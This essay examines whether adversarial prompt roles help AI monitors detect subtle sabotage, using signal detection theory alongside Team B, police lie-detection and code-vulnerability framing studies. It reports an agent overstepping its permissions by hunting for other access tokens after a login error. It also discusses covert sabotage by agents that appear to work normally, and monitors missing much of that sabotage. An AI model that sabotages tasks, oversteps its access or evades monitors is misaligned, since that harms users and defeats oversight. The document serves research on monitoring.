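# Adversarial roles for AI monitors: do they improve the detection of subtle sabotage?

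## What an adversarial role is and how its effect is measured

An AI monitor is a language model that reads another AI system's actions or code and gives a verdict, such as block or allow, or a score for how suspicious the work looks. Monitors exist because AI agents (language models that run commands, edit files and send messages on a user's behalf) now do more than people can check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor in everyday use that reads the user's requests and the commands the coding agent Claude Code proposes to run, and blocks any commands it classifies as dangerous. New sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have started with this monitor on since August 2026, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

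An adversarial role tells a monitor to suspect the work it reviews, attack it or argue against it, whereas a neutral prompt asks for an ordinary review. The role is meant to help the monitor find more problems, including those that someone has carefully disguised. It probably does, but a monitor can also find more problems just by flagging more work as suspicious, and most of the difficulty in judging adversarial roles comes from this.

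### Sabotage and honest mistakes

In its 2025 account of SHADE-Arena, a set of tests for covert misbehaviour by AI agents, Anthropic describes sabotage as a model secretly working against the user's intentions while appearing to do its normal job. Sabotage is subtle when the deliberate harm to a task passes for honest work or an honest mistake.

Suppose an agent writes a function that decides who may open a file, and the function misses one case. A careless agent and a malicious one can both write exactly the same function. Evidence of intent has to come from the agent's other actions, its reasoning if anyone can read it, or a series of errors that all favour the same outcome. A monitor that sees only the code may be unable to tell sabotage from a mistake.

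Anthropic's account of auto mode lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. It may be overeager, trying to help but overstepping what the user would approve. It may misunderstand how much a command will affect. Someone may have hijacked it with instructions planted in a file or web page, which is known as prompt injection. Or it may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own. These causes can look alike. In one case from the company's incident log, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and, without asking, began to search configuration files for other access tokens. This was overeagerness, but the same commands would be equally consistent with attempted theft.

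The cause matters a good deal for a monitor that is supposed to detect sabotage, but little for auto mode, which blocks the action in all four cases. *Gram* (2026), a Google DeepMind framework for testing whether agents commit sabotage, put Gemini models through 17 simulated deployments and found misbehaviour in about 2–3% of the runs. The simulations were built to tempt the models into sabotage, yet overeagerness explained many of the cases that looked like it.

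Whoever designs a test of a monitor has to decide whether an honest bug counts as harmful. Flagging an honest bug is correct in a test of bug-finding but an error in a test of sabotage detection that uses honest bugs as the comparison. A role can therefore look excellent on the first test and useless on the second, even if the monitor behaves the same way in both.

### What the role changes

Neutral and adversarial prompts can differ by a few words. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that look for security flaws in code. Its neutral prompt is "Review the following code to identify whether it is safe or vulnerable." For the same code and task, one alarming version adds only that an automated analysis had already marked the code as vulnerable, and another adds a warning that a missed flaw can lead to a security breach.

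The prompts in *MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) differ much more from each other. The reviewers read a diff, a list of proposed changes to a program, and approve or decline it. The adversarial prompt casts the reviewer as a pentester, a person whose job is to break into systems to expose their weaknesses.

| | Neutral prompt | Adversarial prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Who the reviewer is | A senior engineer doing an ordinary review | A pentester |
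| What it must do | Judge the quality and correctness of the code | "Read the diff below and try to write a concrete exploit" |
| What it must produce | A verdict with a short reason | A list of every change, the exact attack, and the type of flaw |
| When it declines | At its own judgement | When it has written a working exploit |

The pentester prompt differs from the neutral one in several ways at once, and four of them need separating.

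The first is the expectation of wrongdoing. Asking a monitor for an exploit implies that there is one to find. The alarming prompt in Shahriar and colleagues that mentions an earlier verdict changes almost nothing except this expectation, so it tests the effect of expectation fairly cleanly. Their warning about breaches differs slightly because it makes a missed flaw seem more serious without making a flaw seem more likely. Both prompts give the monitor a reason to flag code on weaker evidence.

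The pentester prompt also sets out a search procedure. The reviewer must list each modified route, function and setting, take the position of a user with few privileges, and write out the web request that would do the damage, along with the protection that the change removed or bypassed. Following this procedure makes the reviewer examine parts of the diff that a senior engineer might skim, so it may find evidence that the neutral reviewer didn't have. Extra evidence is the most obvious way a role could make a monitor better at detecting sabotage rather than just more suspicious.

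An adversarial role can also include a duty to oppose. A devil's advocate, for example, is a person or model assigned to argue against a view regardless of what they believe. The pentester prompt imposes a mild form of this duty, since the reviewer must attack the code but may give up and report that it found no exploit. A stricter role would not allow this. However, an argument that someone was required to make shows how good a case is available, but is weak evidence of whether they find it convincing.

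Last comes the way of weighing explanations, by which I mean the rule that turns evidence into a verdict.

The pentester may decline only if it has a working exploit, a stricter standard than the senior engineer's. This rule pushes the monitor to flag less, even though the prompt's tone encourages it to flag more. The prompt also doesn't tell the monitor to consider whether the flaw was deliberate, and an exploit would work just as well if the flaw were an honest mistake. A role aimed at sabotage could instead tell the monitor to compare sabotage and honest error as explanations and look for evidence that doesn't fit one of them well.

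If the pentester does better than the senior engineer, any of the four could be responsible, and comparing the two whole prompts cannot show which.

### Hits, false alarms and the ROC curve

Two numbers describe how a monitor performs on a set of test items. The hit rate, also called recall, is the share of harmful items it flags. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless items it flags. Some sources give the false-negative rate, which is the share of harmful items the monitor misses, or one minus the hit rate.

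The hit rate and the false-alarm rate both depend on the monitor's threshold, which is how suspicious something must look before the monitor flags it. In SHADE-Arena, the monitor rated each transcript for suspicion, and Anthropic counted a score of 80 out of 100 as detection. With a threshold of 60, the same scores would yield at least as many hits and false alarms. Each threshold gives one pair of rates, called an operating point. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A monitor that guesses at random lies on the diagonal, where the two rates are equal. A better monitor's curve bends towards the corner where the hit rate is 100% and the false-alarm rate is zero.

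The area under this curve, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC depends only on how the monitor ranks the items, so a role that adds ten points to every score doesn't change it.

An adversarial role can thus move the monitor along its existing curve, so that detections and false alarms rise or fall together, or move it to a better curve, so that it detects more sabotage at the same false-alarm rate.

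### Separating discrimination from threshold

Studies often report only one operating point for each prompt, which is not enough to draw a curve. Signal detection theory still offers a way to separate the two effects. It assumes that each item presents some amount of apparent evidence of harm. This amount varies around a low average for harmless items and a higher average for harmful ones, and the two distributions overlap. The monitor flags any item whose apparent evidence exceeds its threshold.

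Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime") and also called sensitivity, is the distance between the two averages, measured in units of the scatter. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the point midway between the averages. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

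c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z(p) gives the point on the standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) below which a proportion p of the area lies. So z(0.50) = 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. A positive c means the monitor is cautious and needs a lot of evidence before it flags anything. The formulas assume that both scatters follow a bell curve and have the same spread (the equal-variance assumption).

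Take a neutral monitor that catches 60% of sabotage and flags 5% of honest work. Here z(0.60) is 0.253 and z(0.05) is −1.645, so d′ is 0.253 + 1.645, or about 1.90, and c is about 0.70. Now give the monitor an adversarial role, and suppose the hit rate climbs to 80%. What this means depends entirely on the false alarms:

| Monitor | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
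| Neutral prompt | 60% | 5% | 1.90 | 0.70 | 77.5% |
| Role that only lowers the threshold | 80% | 14.5% | 1.90 | 0.11 | 82.8% |
| Role that improves discrimination | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 | 87.5% |
| Role that harms discrimination | 80% | 25% | 1.52 | −0.08 | 77.5% |

All three roles raise the detection rate from 60% to 80%, but their false alarm rates differ. The role with 5% false alarms improves the monitor, and the role with 25% makes it worse. The neutral monitor could have matched the role with 14.5% by using a lower threshold. If a study reports only the rise in detection, readers can't tell which of these happened.

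In the table, the role that improves discrimination has a lower c than the neutral prompt, even though their false-alarm rates are the same. This is because c is measured from the midpoint between honest work and sabotage. The role leaves the threshold in the same place relative to honest work but moves sabotage further away, which shifts the midpoint.

Balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rate and the share of harmless items correctly passed, does not solve the problem either, because it rises by five points for the role that only lowers the threshold. Dong and colleagues found the same pattern in real language models when they studied how well the models judge whether an action is warranted. They shifted the models' criterion, either by adjusting internal activations or by training models on the adjusted versions' behaviour, without significantly changing sensitivity. Accuracy rose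 in models that had started out too conservative and fell in models that had started out too permissive. An adversarial role could likewise raise the accuracy of a monitor that flags too little without making it better at recognising sabotage.

Models with similar accuracy can also make opposite errors. On When2Call, a test of when a model should use a tool, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini scored 0.65 and 0.64 in balanced accuracy. Gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

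In theory, a change in how much sabotage a reviewer expects should, by itself, shift only the threshold. A reviewer who follows Bayes' rule starts with prior odds of sabotage and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under sabotage than under honest work. A prompt that presents sabotage as common raises the prior odds by the same factor for every item, so the ranking of the items and the ROC curve stay the same. Under the equal-variance model, multiplying the prior odds by r lowers c by ln(r)/d′. Moving from 60% hits and 5% false alarms to 80% and 14.5% lowers c by about 0.59, which is the change such a reviewer would make if its prior odds of sabotage tripled.

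The theory's central assumption, according to *Represented but misread* (2026), is that influences on bias move the criterion without changing sensitivity. Language models may not follow Bayes' rule, so a study of adversarial roles has to test this assumption.

The criterion also reflects influences other than suspicion, such as a model's preference for one answer word. Dong and colleagues checked for this by reversing their questions, so that "No" meant "act". In four of the 16 models they tested, a preference for answering "No" accounted for most of the apparent caution; the other twelve were still conservative after accounting for that preference. A monitor that answers "Is this sabotage?" and a monitor that answers "Is this safe?" might therefore differ only because of the wording. Dong and colleagues also note that a criterion estimated from yes-or-no labels depends on the mix of examples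 in the test. A comparison of two prompts by c should therefore use the same items for both.

### Real monitors

In 2025 Anthropic found that the best monitor it had tested, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, could catch 80% of covert side tasks only by also flagging more than 20% of harmless runs. Its d′ was therefore below about 1.7.

Anthropic has measured auto mode, a system in use, at two operating points. The first stage is instructed to "err on the side of blocking" and answers yes or no without reasoning. If it flags an action, a second stage reads the same input with a different final instruction and reasons before it decides. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real commands from its own employees' sessions, and misses on 52 real cases of overeager behaviour. The first stage alone had 8.5% false alarms and missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions. With both stages, false alarms fell to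 0.4% and misses rose to 17%.

By the formulas, d′ rises from about 2.88 to about 3.61, and c from −0.07 to 0.85. The second stage makes the monitor much more reluctant to block, as expected, but it also seems to make it better at telling actions it should block from those it should allow. If Anthropic had only raised the first stage's threshold until false alarms fell to 0.4%, the equal-variance model predicts that hits would have dropped to about 59%, whereas with the second stage they dropped only to 83%. Careful reasoning seems the likely cause, but the evidence is thin because there were only 52 cases and the final instruction changed along with the reasoning. These agents were also not trying to hide anything, so comparing these figures with the 2025 result would not measure progress on detecting sabotage.

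A later test shows why a hit rate should be read alongside a false-alarm rate. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Because every command in that comparison was dangerous, it provides no false-alarm rate, and a monitor that blocked 89% of all commands at random would have scored just as well. Auto mode is very unlikely to be such a monitor, but the evidence for that is its low false-alarm rate in the earlier evaluation, which used different data.

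### When the spreads are unequal

The equal-variance assumption is convenient but quite possibly wrong for monitors. Plotting z(H) against z(F) at several thresholds tests it. Equal variances give a straight line with a slope of 1. If the evidence varies more across harmful items than across harmless ones, the slope is below 1. This is plausibly true of sabotage, since some of it is blatant and some nearly invisible.

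Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, ran this check on three small language models that answered factual questions. The evidence was the probability a model gave to its own answer, and the signal was a correct answer. The slopes ranged from 0.52 to 0.84, while studies of human recognition memory typically find about 0.80. Factual recall is very different from reviewing code, but the result suggests that a d′ computed from a single operating point may be unreliable.

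A line through auto mode's two operating points has a slope of about 0.43. A monitor with spreads that unequal could have produced both points by moving its threshold, without any gain in discrimination. This slope is a little below Cacioli's range. The second stage probably does improve discrimination, but two points are not enough to establish that.

It is better to collect suspicion scores, trace the whole ROC curve under each prompt and compare the areas under the curves (AUC), because the AUC doesn't assume that the scores follow bell curves. The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. On one set of questions in Cacioli's study, Mistral-7B-Instruct scored higher than Llama-3-8B-Instruct on dₐ, a version of d′ that allows for unequal spreads (1.97 to 1.39), but lower on AUC (0.713 to 0.773). Cacioli warns that the dₐ estimates for Mistral shifted a lot with the way the scores were grouped,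 which suggests trusting the AUC here. However, the AUC averages over every false-alarm rate, including rates that nobody would tolerate in practice, so it would be useful for a study of roles to report the hit rate at a fixed, low false-alarm rate as well.

### Calibration and base rate

Some monitors report a probability that the work is sabotage, and people may want to act on that number directly. A monitor is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 30% of the items to which it assigns a 30% chance of sabotage should be sabotage. Calibration is separate from discrimination, the ability to tell sabotage from other work. If 2% of items are sabotage, a monitor that outputs 2% for every item is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding them. An adversarial role might also worsen calibration without affecting discrimination, by making every probability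 far too high while leaving the ranking and the AUC unchanged.

The base rate is the share of all reviewed items that are harmful. Hit and false-alarm rates do not depend on it directly, because the first is calculated only over harmful items and the second only over harmless ones, but calibration and the fraction of flags that are correct do. Test sets seldom match the base rate of real work. The set that Shahriar and colleagues used to measure false alarms pairs 435 vulnerable pieces of code with 435 harmless ones, whereas sabotage in deployment may be so rare that most flags would be false even at a low false-alarm rate.

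## What happens when people are told to expect deception

People follow Bayes' rule only loosely, so expecting wrongdoing may change more than their threshold for flagging it. Psychologists have tested this in many experiments. In the most famous attempt to apply the idea, the US government asked a team of suspicious outsiders to reassess its intelligence on the Soviet Union.

### Team A and Team B

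By 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, believed that the National Intelligence Estimates were underestimating Soviet strategic weapons. The CIA and other agencies wrote these official assessments together. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) reports that the board proposed a "competitive analysis" to President Ford in August 1975. William Colby, then director of central intelligence, put the board off because he doubted that an ad hoc group could do better than the whole intelligence community. The board asked again in April 1976, and Colby's successor, George Bush, agreed.

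The agencies' analysts, who were already working on the 1976 estimate, became Team A. Three B Teams received the same data. Two studied technical questions, the accuracy of Soviet missiles and the state of low-altitude air defence. The third, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, studied Soviet objectives and is the one people now call "Team B". According to the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), those present included Paul Wolfowitz, William Van Cleave and General Daniel Graham, and Pipes hoped to recruit Paul Nitze as well.

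Members of the advisory board helped choose the teams, and for the team on Soviet objectives they chose people who already thought the official estimates were too mild. Senator Daniel Moynihan defended this choice in separate views printed with the Senate report. He argued that the purpose was to find out why past estimates had been misleading, so it made sense to pick people who disagreed with the estimators. Senator Gary Hart objected that the members had known views and also a mandate to advocate a specific position. If Hart was right, Team B had an adversarial role as well as its own convictions.

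Team B concluded that Soviet leaders were building forces to fight and win a nuclear war. In its view, they rejected mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that neither side can gain from such a war because both would be destroyed. In *Team B the Reality Behind the Myth*, his later defence of the exercise, Pipes accused the CIA of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that the other side thinks as you do. Team A's position was less uniform than the contest made it appear. The State Department's published text of the 1976 estimate contains one argument that the Soviets saw decisive superiority as a practical goal and another that the question was much more open in Soviet thinking.

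Team B's handling of missing evidence is most relevant to subtle sabotage, which also leaves little evidence. The US Navy would not release its data on anti-submarine warfare to Team B or the CIA. Team B took the available evidence as a sign of much more Soviet research, including work on detecting submarines without sound. It admitted that only more data could settle the extent of this work, but objected that the official estimate treated the chance of advanced research as zero. According to the official estimate, Soviet research on missile defence had continued at about the same scale after the 1972 treaty limiting such systems. From this, Team B inferred that the technology was probably better than estimated.

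The first objection is correct but weak, because almost any hidden programme has a chance above zero. Failing to find something that an opponent would hide is weak evidence that it doesn't exist, but it should still lower the estimate slightly. Suppose an analyst gives a secret programme a 20% chance of existing, and thinks such a programme would escape notice 70% of the time. Finding no trace should lower the 20% to about 15%. An analyst who leaves it at 20% has ignored the search, and one who raises it is treating a clean record as a sign of good concealment, so no search result could reassure them.

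### Who was right about the Soviet Union

Several of Team B's specific claims were inaccurate. It expected perhaps 500 Backfire bombers to have been built by early 1984, but the Soviet Union had 235 that year. Raymond Garthoff of the Brookings Institution, writing after most of the records had become public, judged that virtually all of the team's criticisms had proved wrong. He added that on several important points, its corrections to the official estimates always made the threat look larger.

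Team B's defenders point to errors in the intelligence estimates it challenged. Senator Malcolm Wallop wrote that the estimates had been out of touch for ten years in a row, judging first that the Soviets would not try to build as many missiles as the United States, then that they were unlikely to exceed that number substantially, and then that they would not seek the ability to win a nuclear war. Team B also pointed out that the 1970 estimate had put the Soviet military budget at about half its real size. The National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, still defends Team B. Its *From the Archives* (2025) reprints parts of the Team B report and argues that some of the faults the report criticised, such as viewing each weapons programme in isolation, persist in American assessments.

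Pipes said in 2003 that events had completely vindicated the claim that Soviet nuclear strategy differed from the American one. Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia University, seems to offer the best way to reconcile this with the failed forecasts. Virtually nobody disputed that Soviet plans for fighting a war, if one came, were clearly offensive, but the evidence indicated that Soviet leaders were strongly committed to avoiding such a war. Team B had good evidence about military doctrine but did not clearly separate it from political intent.

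The two sides are largely counting different errors. Wallop lists threats that Team A missed, and Garthoff lists threats that Team B exaggerated. Both lists could be accurate, and we would expect both if Team B had applied a lower threshold to the same evidence. They would also fit if Team B was better or worse than Team A at telling real threats from false ones, since nobody has a full count of hits and false alarms for either team.

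### Why one exercise cannot settle the matter

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found outside review legitimate but concluded that the choice of members had "predetermined" the outcome on Soviet objectives. It also complained that the organisers cast the agencies as doves when their analysts held a wide range of views, and that the agencies sent fairly junior specialists to debate prestigious outsiders. Hart called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. Bush himself later concluded that the approach lent itself to manipulation.

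Even if everyone involved had honest intentions, the design could not have shown whether competing teams work. The organisers selected Team B's members for their beliefs, so nobody can separate the effect of competition from the effect of those beliefs. They did not include a third team of people who thought the estimates were too alarming. The exercise also covered only one large question, and its answer is still disputed.

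The committee called the technical panels' results the most rewarding and described real give-and-take between the two sides. This may mean competition helps when a question has a checkable answer, but these panels also had different members, so the comparison is weak evidence at best.

A proper test would randomly assign analysts to a sceptical or a neutral team, give both many cases with known answers, and count errors in each direction. There seems to be no controlled evidence of this kind on competing intelligence teams. The nearest experiments instead assign one member of a group to dissent. The committee relied on documents and interviews for its own inquiry, and declined to judge which team's estimates were correct. Wallop was surely right to protest that the quality of an estimate depends above all on its accuracy. The CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977) considers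 whether to discard the B Team's report or treat it as "a useful but unsteady step in the right direction".

### Police officers who presume guilt

In lie-detection experiments, unlike in the Team B episode, the experimenter knows who is lying. People in these experiments can barely tell lies from truths, and they lean towards belief. *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* cites a meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo of more than 200 studies, in which people correctly judged 54% of statements overall, 61% of truths and only 47% of lies. If a hit is a lie judged to be a lie, the hit rate is 47% and the false-alarm rate is 39%, which gives a d′ (discrimination) of about 0.20 and a c (threshold) of about 0.18.

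Police officers, by contrast, lean toward judging that people are lying. Meissner and Kassin (2002), in *He's Guilty!*, tested 44 investigators from Florida and Ontario, 20 untrained students, and 20 students trained to look for signs of lying. Each person watched eight suspects deny a crime, four of them guilty and four innocent. Neither training nor experience affected how well people told true denials from false ones, but both appeared to make them readier to answer "deceit". The investigators were also more confident than the students. Meissner and Kassin's review of earlier studies found the same bias toward judging people deceptive.

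Officers differ from students in many ways, so the bias might come from the kind of people who join the police. An earlier experiment by Kassin and Fong partly addresses this. They randomly assigned students to training in the Reid Technique, a police method that teaches officers to read guilt from posture, eye contact and similar behaviour. *A critical appraisal of modern police interrogations* (Kassin, 2006) reports that trained students were less accurate and more confident than untrained ones, with a bias towards guilt. However, this training gives people cues as well as suspicion, and poor cues could explain the loss of accuracy.

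Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) give the fullest numbers, in *I'd Know a False Confession if I Saw One*. They asked prison inmates to confess on tape, once to the crime that had put them in prison and once to a crime they had not committed. They played ten of these confessions, five true and five false, to 57 investigators and 61 students. The investigators accepted 63.8% of the true confessions and the students 62.9%, but the investigators accepted 67.1% of the false confessions and the students only 46.1%.

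This design also distinguishes expecting lies from expecting guilt. Either expectation would lead an officer to disbelieve a denial, but an officer who expected lies would reject too many confessions, while one who expected guilt would accept too many. The investigators accepted too many, so they were expecting guilt and were quite willing to believe a suspect whose statement supported it.

Kassin and colleagues tested whether the investigators did badly only because false confessions are much rarer in police work than in the experiment. They told 20 new investigators and 21 new students that exactly half the confessions were true. These participants watched the videotapes, so the fair comparison is with the earlier participants who watched them without this information. The d′ and c values below come from applying the standard formulas to the group averages.

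| Group and instruction | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators, "some" are true | 57.9% | 73.6% | −0.43 | −0.42 |
| Investigators, half are true | 50.0% | 53.0% | −0.08 | −0.04 |
| Students, "some" are true | 55.9% | 50.3% | 0.14 | −0.08 |
| Students, half are true | 53.3% | 45.7% | 0.19 | 0.01 |

One sentence about the base rate removed nearly all of the investigators' bias, but they still did no better than guessing. Their d′ rose from below zero, slightly worse than guessing, to about zero. With ten confessions and small groups, I would not read much into that rise. Their confidence stayed high even after this correction, at 7.03 on a ten-point scale against 5.74 for the students.

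The precision of the instruction may matter. In the 2002 study, the investigators were told only that between a quarter and three quarters of the suspects were lying, and they kept their bias.

### Suspicion as an instruction

Police officers may already be suspicious, but experimenters have also made ordinary people suspicious, usually by warning them that someone might lie. In *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine (2021) reviews three decades of this work, much of it his own. He concludes that suspicion makes people better at recognising lies and worse at recognising truths, and that the gains and losses average out. In one of the experiments behind this conclusion, 91 participants judged taped denials of cheating under three levels of suspicion. The results fitted these opposing effects better than the rival idea that moderate suspicion is best.

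A lower threshold produces this pattern when discrimination is poor. Suppose that a warning moves people from recognising 47% of lies and 61% of truths to recognising 57% of lies and 51% of truths. The average of the two rates is still 54%, and d′ is still about 0.20. Whether the warning was worth giving then depends on how common lies are. In a model that Levine developed with Hee Sun Park, overall accuracy is the average of the two rates, weighted by the proportions of lies and truths among the messages. The warning lowers accuracy from about 60% to 52% if nine messages in ten are honest, but raises it from about 48% to 56% if nine in ten are lies.

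Studies disagree on whether suspicion helps people detect deception. In *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection*, Stel, Schwarz and colleagues (2020) review several experiments that found suspicion had little or no effect on accuracy and one that found it made experts worse. In another, suspicion improved the detection of lies, while accuracy on truths was highest at moderate suspicion, which would make moderate suspicion better than none. They also cite evidence that people who know the correct signs of lying do better when they distrust the speaker.

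Stel and colleagues' own experiments point the opposite way. In the first, 93 students watched eight videos of people who had or had not stolen money. Half the students squinted, to induce distrust, and half opened their eyes wide, to induce trust. The distrustful students rated truth-tellers as more deceitful than liars, by 0.89 standard deviations, while the trusting students rated liars as more deceitful, by 1.07. In a second experiment, distrustful participants rated truth-tellers as more deceitful than liars by an even larger margin. The researchers suggest that distrust makes people rely on false beliefs about how liars behave.

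Levine doubts this, with good reason. Cues such as averted eyes are nearly useless, and relying on a useless cue should bring people down to chance rather than far below it. The reversal more likely comes from a few unusual speakers, such as smooth liars and awkward honest people. Eight videos are too few for their effects to cancel out.

Suspicion does seem to help in two situations. One is when people would not otherwise have considered deception. Levine gives the example of research assistants who pose as participants in psychology experiments. The real participants almost never suspect them, so the detection rate is near zero. Asking people whether someone is lying is enough to make them consider the possibility, and most laboratory studies do ask. A neutral prompt that asks an AI monitor whether code is safe has the same effect, so an adversarial role can add less.

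The other situation is when the judge can check what they are told. Outside the laboratory, people mostly catch lies by comparing statements with facts, asking about motives and using what they already know. Levine expects careful, sceptical thought to improve accuracy in proportion to how informative that material is. Stel and colleagues distinguish suspicion, which is uncertainty about someone's motives, from distrust, which is a negative expectation of those motives. Suspicious people are more willing to look for more information. Most of these experiments give judges a short video and nothing to look up, so this benefit could hardly have shown up in the results.

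### Rare targets and early stopping

Research on visual search shows that expectations can change how people search as well as what they conclude. Well below 1% of cases in cancer screening and baggage checks contain a target, according to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a 2005 study in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images with a target in an artificial baggage-screening task from 50% to 1%, and the miss rate rose fourfold. Later studies found the same effect in trained radiologists and security officers.

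Much of this is a change in threshold. *You shall not pass* studied people checking for fake IDs. How often fakes appeared had no detectable effect on d′ (the ability to tell fake IDs from real ones), accounting for under 1% of the variation between people. It accounted for about 19% of the variation in c (the threshold for calling an ID fake), and people who rarely saw a fake were more willing to accept an ID.

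A stricter threshold cannot account for the entire effect of rare targets, according to a research group's grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, explains that rare targets typically lower both hits and false alarms, as a stricter threshold would, but also make people give up sooner when they haven't found anything. Someone who stops early may never look at the part of the image that contains the target, in which case changing their threshold afterwards would not help them detect it.

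Four experiments in *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* fit this second explanation. When targets were rare, people responded more slowly and missed more of them, but false alarms did not change. People who saw targets often therefore discriminated better, since they caught more targets without raising more false alarms. The researchers note that false alarms may have had little room to fall, because there were only about one to six per session.

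Observers who answer "nothing there" hundreds of times in a row sometimes miss a target because they press the key before they have registered what they saw. In one laboratory study, observers who could correct their last response caught such mistakes. A language model can lapse in a different way, by no longer reading a long diff carefully, and expecting more faults might prevent this.

These studies mostly changed how often targets really appeared, and people learned the rate from experience, whereas a prompted monitor is only told a rate. One compromise is to plant artificial targets among the real cases so that the searcher sees targets more often. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested this and found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having a second person screen the same images.

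## What happens when a language model is told to expect faults

The effect of expectation is easier to isolate in language models than in police officers, because a model can read the same code twice under different instructions and carry nothing over from the first reading. Shahriar and colleagues gave eight models 435 vulnerable and 435 harmless functions in C or C++, and changed only the words around the code. The functions came from PrimeVul, a collection of real security flaws that pairs each vulnerable function with its repaired version.

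Each prompt has a reassuring version and an alarming one. Under consequence framing, the alarming version is the warning about security breaches, and the reassuring version says that recognising safe code keeps development moving and prevents delays from false alarms. Task framing asks the model either to "verify that the code follows secure coding guidelines" or to "identify potential violations" of them. Another pair tells the model that an automated analysis marked the code as safe or as vulnerable.

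### Hits and false alarms move together

The table gives the rate under the alarming version minus the rate under the reassuring one, in percentage points, with hits first and false alarms second.

| Model | Consequences | Task | Earlier verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | +21.5 / +21.7 | +11.5 / +13.8 | −9.3 / −10.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +13.6 / +18.7 | +16.9 / +23.4 | +28.1 / +32.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +19.9 / +20.6 | +5.6 / +7.6 | +4.3 / +5.3 |
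| LLaMA 3.3 | +35.0 / +36.8 | +29.7 / +25.7 | +40.9 / +44.6 |
| Mistral Small 3 | +29.7 / +27.3 | +26.0 / +15.3 | −9.4 / −13.5 |

The wording had a large effect on how much the models flagged, but the extra flags fell on harmless functions about as often as on vulnerable ones. The biggest departure in the table, Mistral under task framing, comes from the reassuring version, under which Mistral flagged 81% of the harmless functions and only 66% of the vulnerable ones, so it is not evidence that suspicion helps.

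The full experiment also varied the supposed author of the code, for example from a principal security engineer to a newly hired junior developer. Across all 48 combinations of model and prompt pair, each extra point of hits came with an average of 0.994 extra points of false alarms (correlation 0.965). Precision, the share of flags that are correct, stayed close to 0.5, which is what random flagging would achieve because half of the functions were vulnerable.

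*When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) also found that the rates at which models flagged vulnerable and repaired files moved together, in six models. When the prompt asserted that a particular flaw was present, Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate, for example, rose by 15.0 points for vulnerable files and 13.6 points for repaired ones.

### Alarming words compared with neutral ones

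Comparing the alarming prompt with the neutral one matters more than comparing two loaded prompts, because an adversarial role would normally replace a neutral prompt. A difference in results between two loaded prompts also doesn't show which of them caused it.

Under consequence framing, nearly all of the gap came from reassurance. Hits averaged 25.4 points below neutral with the reassuring version and 0.2 points below with the breach warning. The warning also raised false alarms by only about one point on average, according to the rates in the paper's appendix. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that models already associate looking for vulnerabilities with preventing breaches, so the warning adds little, but that they don't usually consider the consequences of false alarms. Responding to those consequences can be rational, since a reviewer who learns that false alarms do serious harm has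 a reason to demand more evidence. But a stray reassuring sentence in a monitor's prompt could reduce hits by more than an alarming sentence could increase them.

False assurances can also sway models that are checking code for signs of poor design. In *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts*, Fahad, Asif and Tawhid (2026) found that such assurances flipped up to 72% of verdicts. Some of this was obedience, because the prompts also asked the model to answer "none".

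Task framing had the opposite pattern. Compared with neutral framing, asking the models to verify compliance lowered hits by only 3.5 points, but asking them to identify violations raised hits by 16.1 points. Asking for violations is closer to an adversarial role than the breach warning is, because it changes what the model is supposed to look for. Shahriar and colleagues conclude that it makes models find vulnerabilities they would otherwise miss. However, averaging the rates in their appendix shows that false alarms on harmless functions rose by about 20 points, more than hits did.

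Telling the model that the code had earlier been judged "vulnerable" is the cleanest test of expectation, and the effect varied by model. Compared with the neutral prompt, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's hits by 16.1 points and its false alarms by 20.2, but lowered GPT 5.2's hits by 9.0 points and its false alarms by 8.3. Mistral also flagged less after an explicit verdict, but flagged more when the prompt said only that the code had not passed its security checks. Shahriar and colleagues have no explanation for these reversals. People writing adversarial prompts therefore can't assume that a blunter accusation will make the monitor flag more code.

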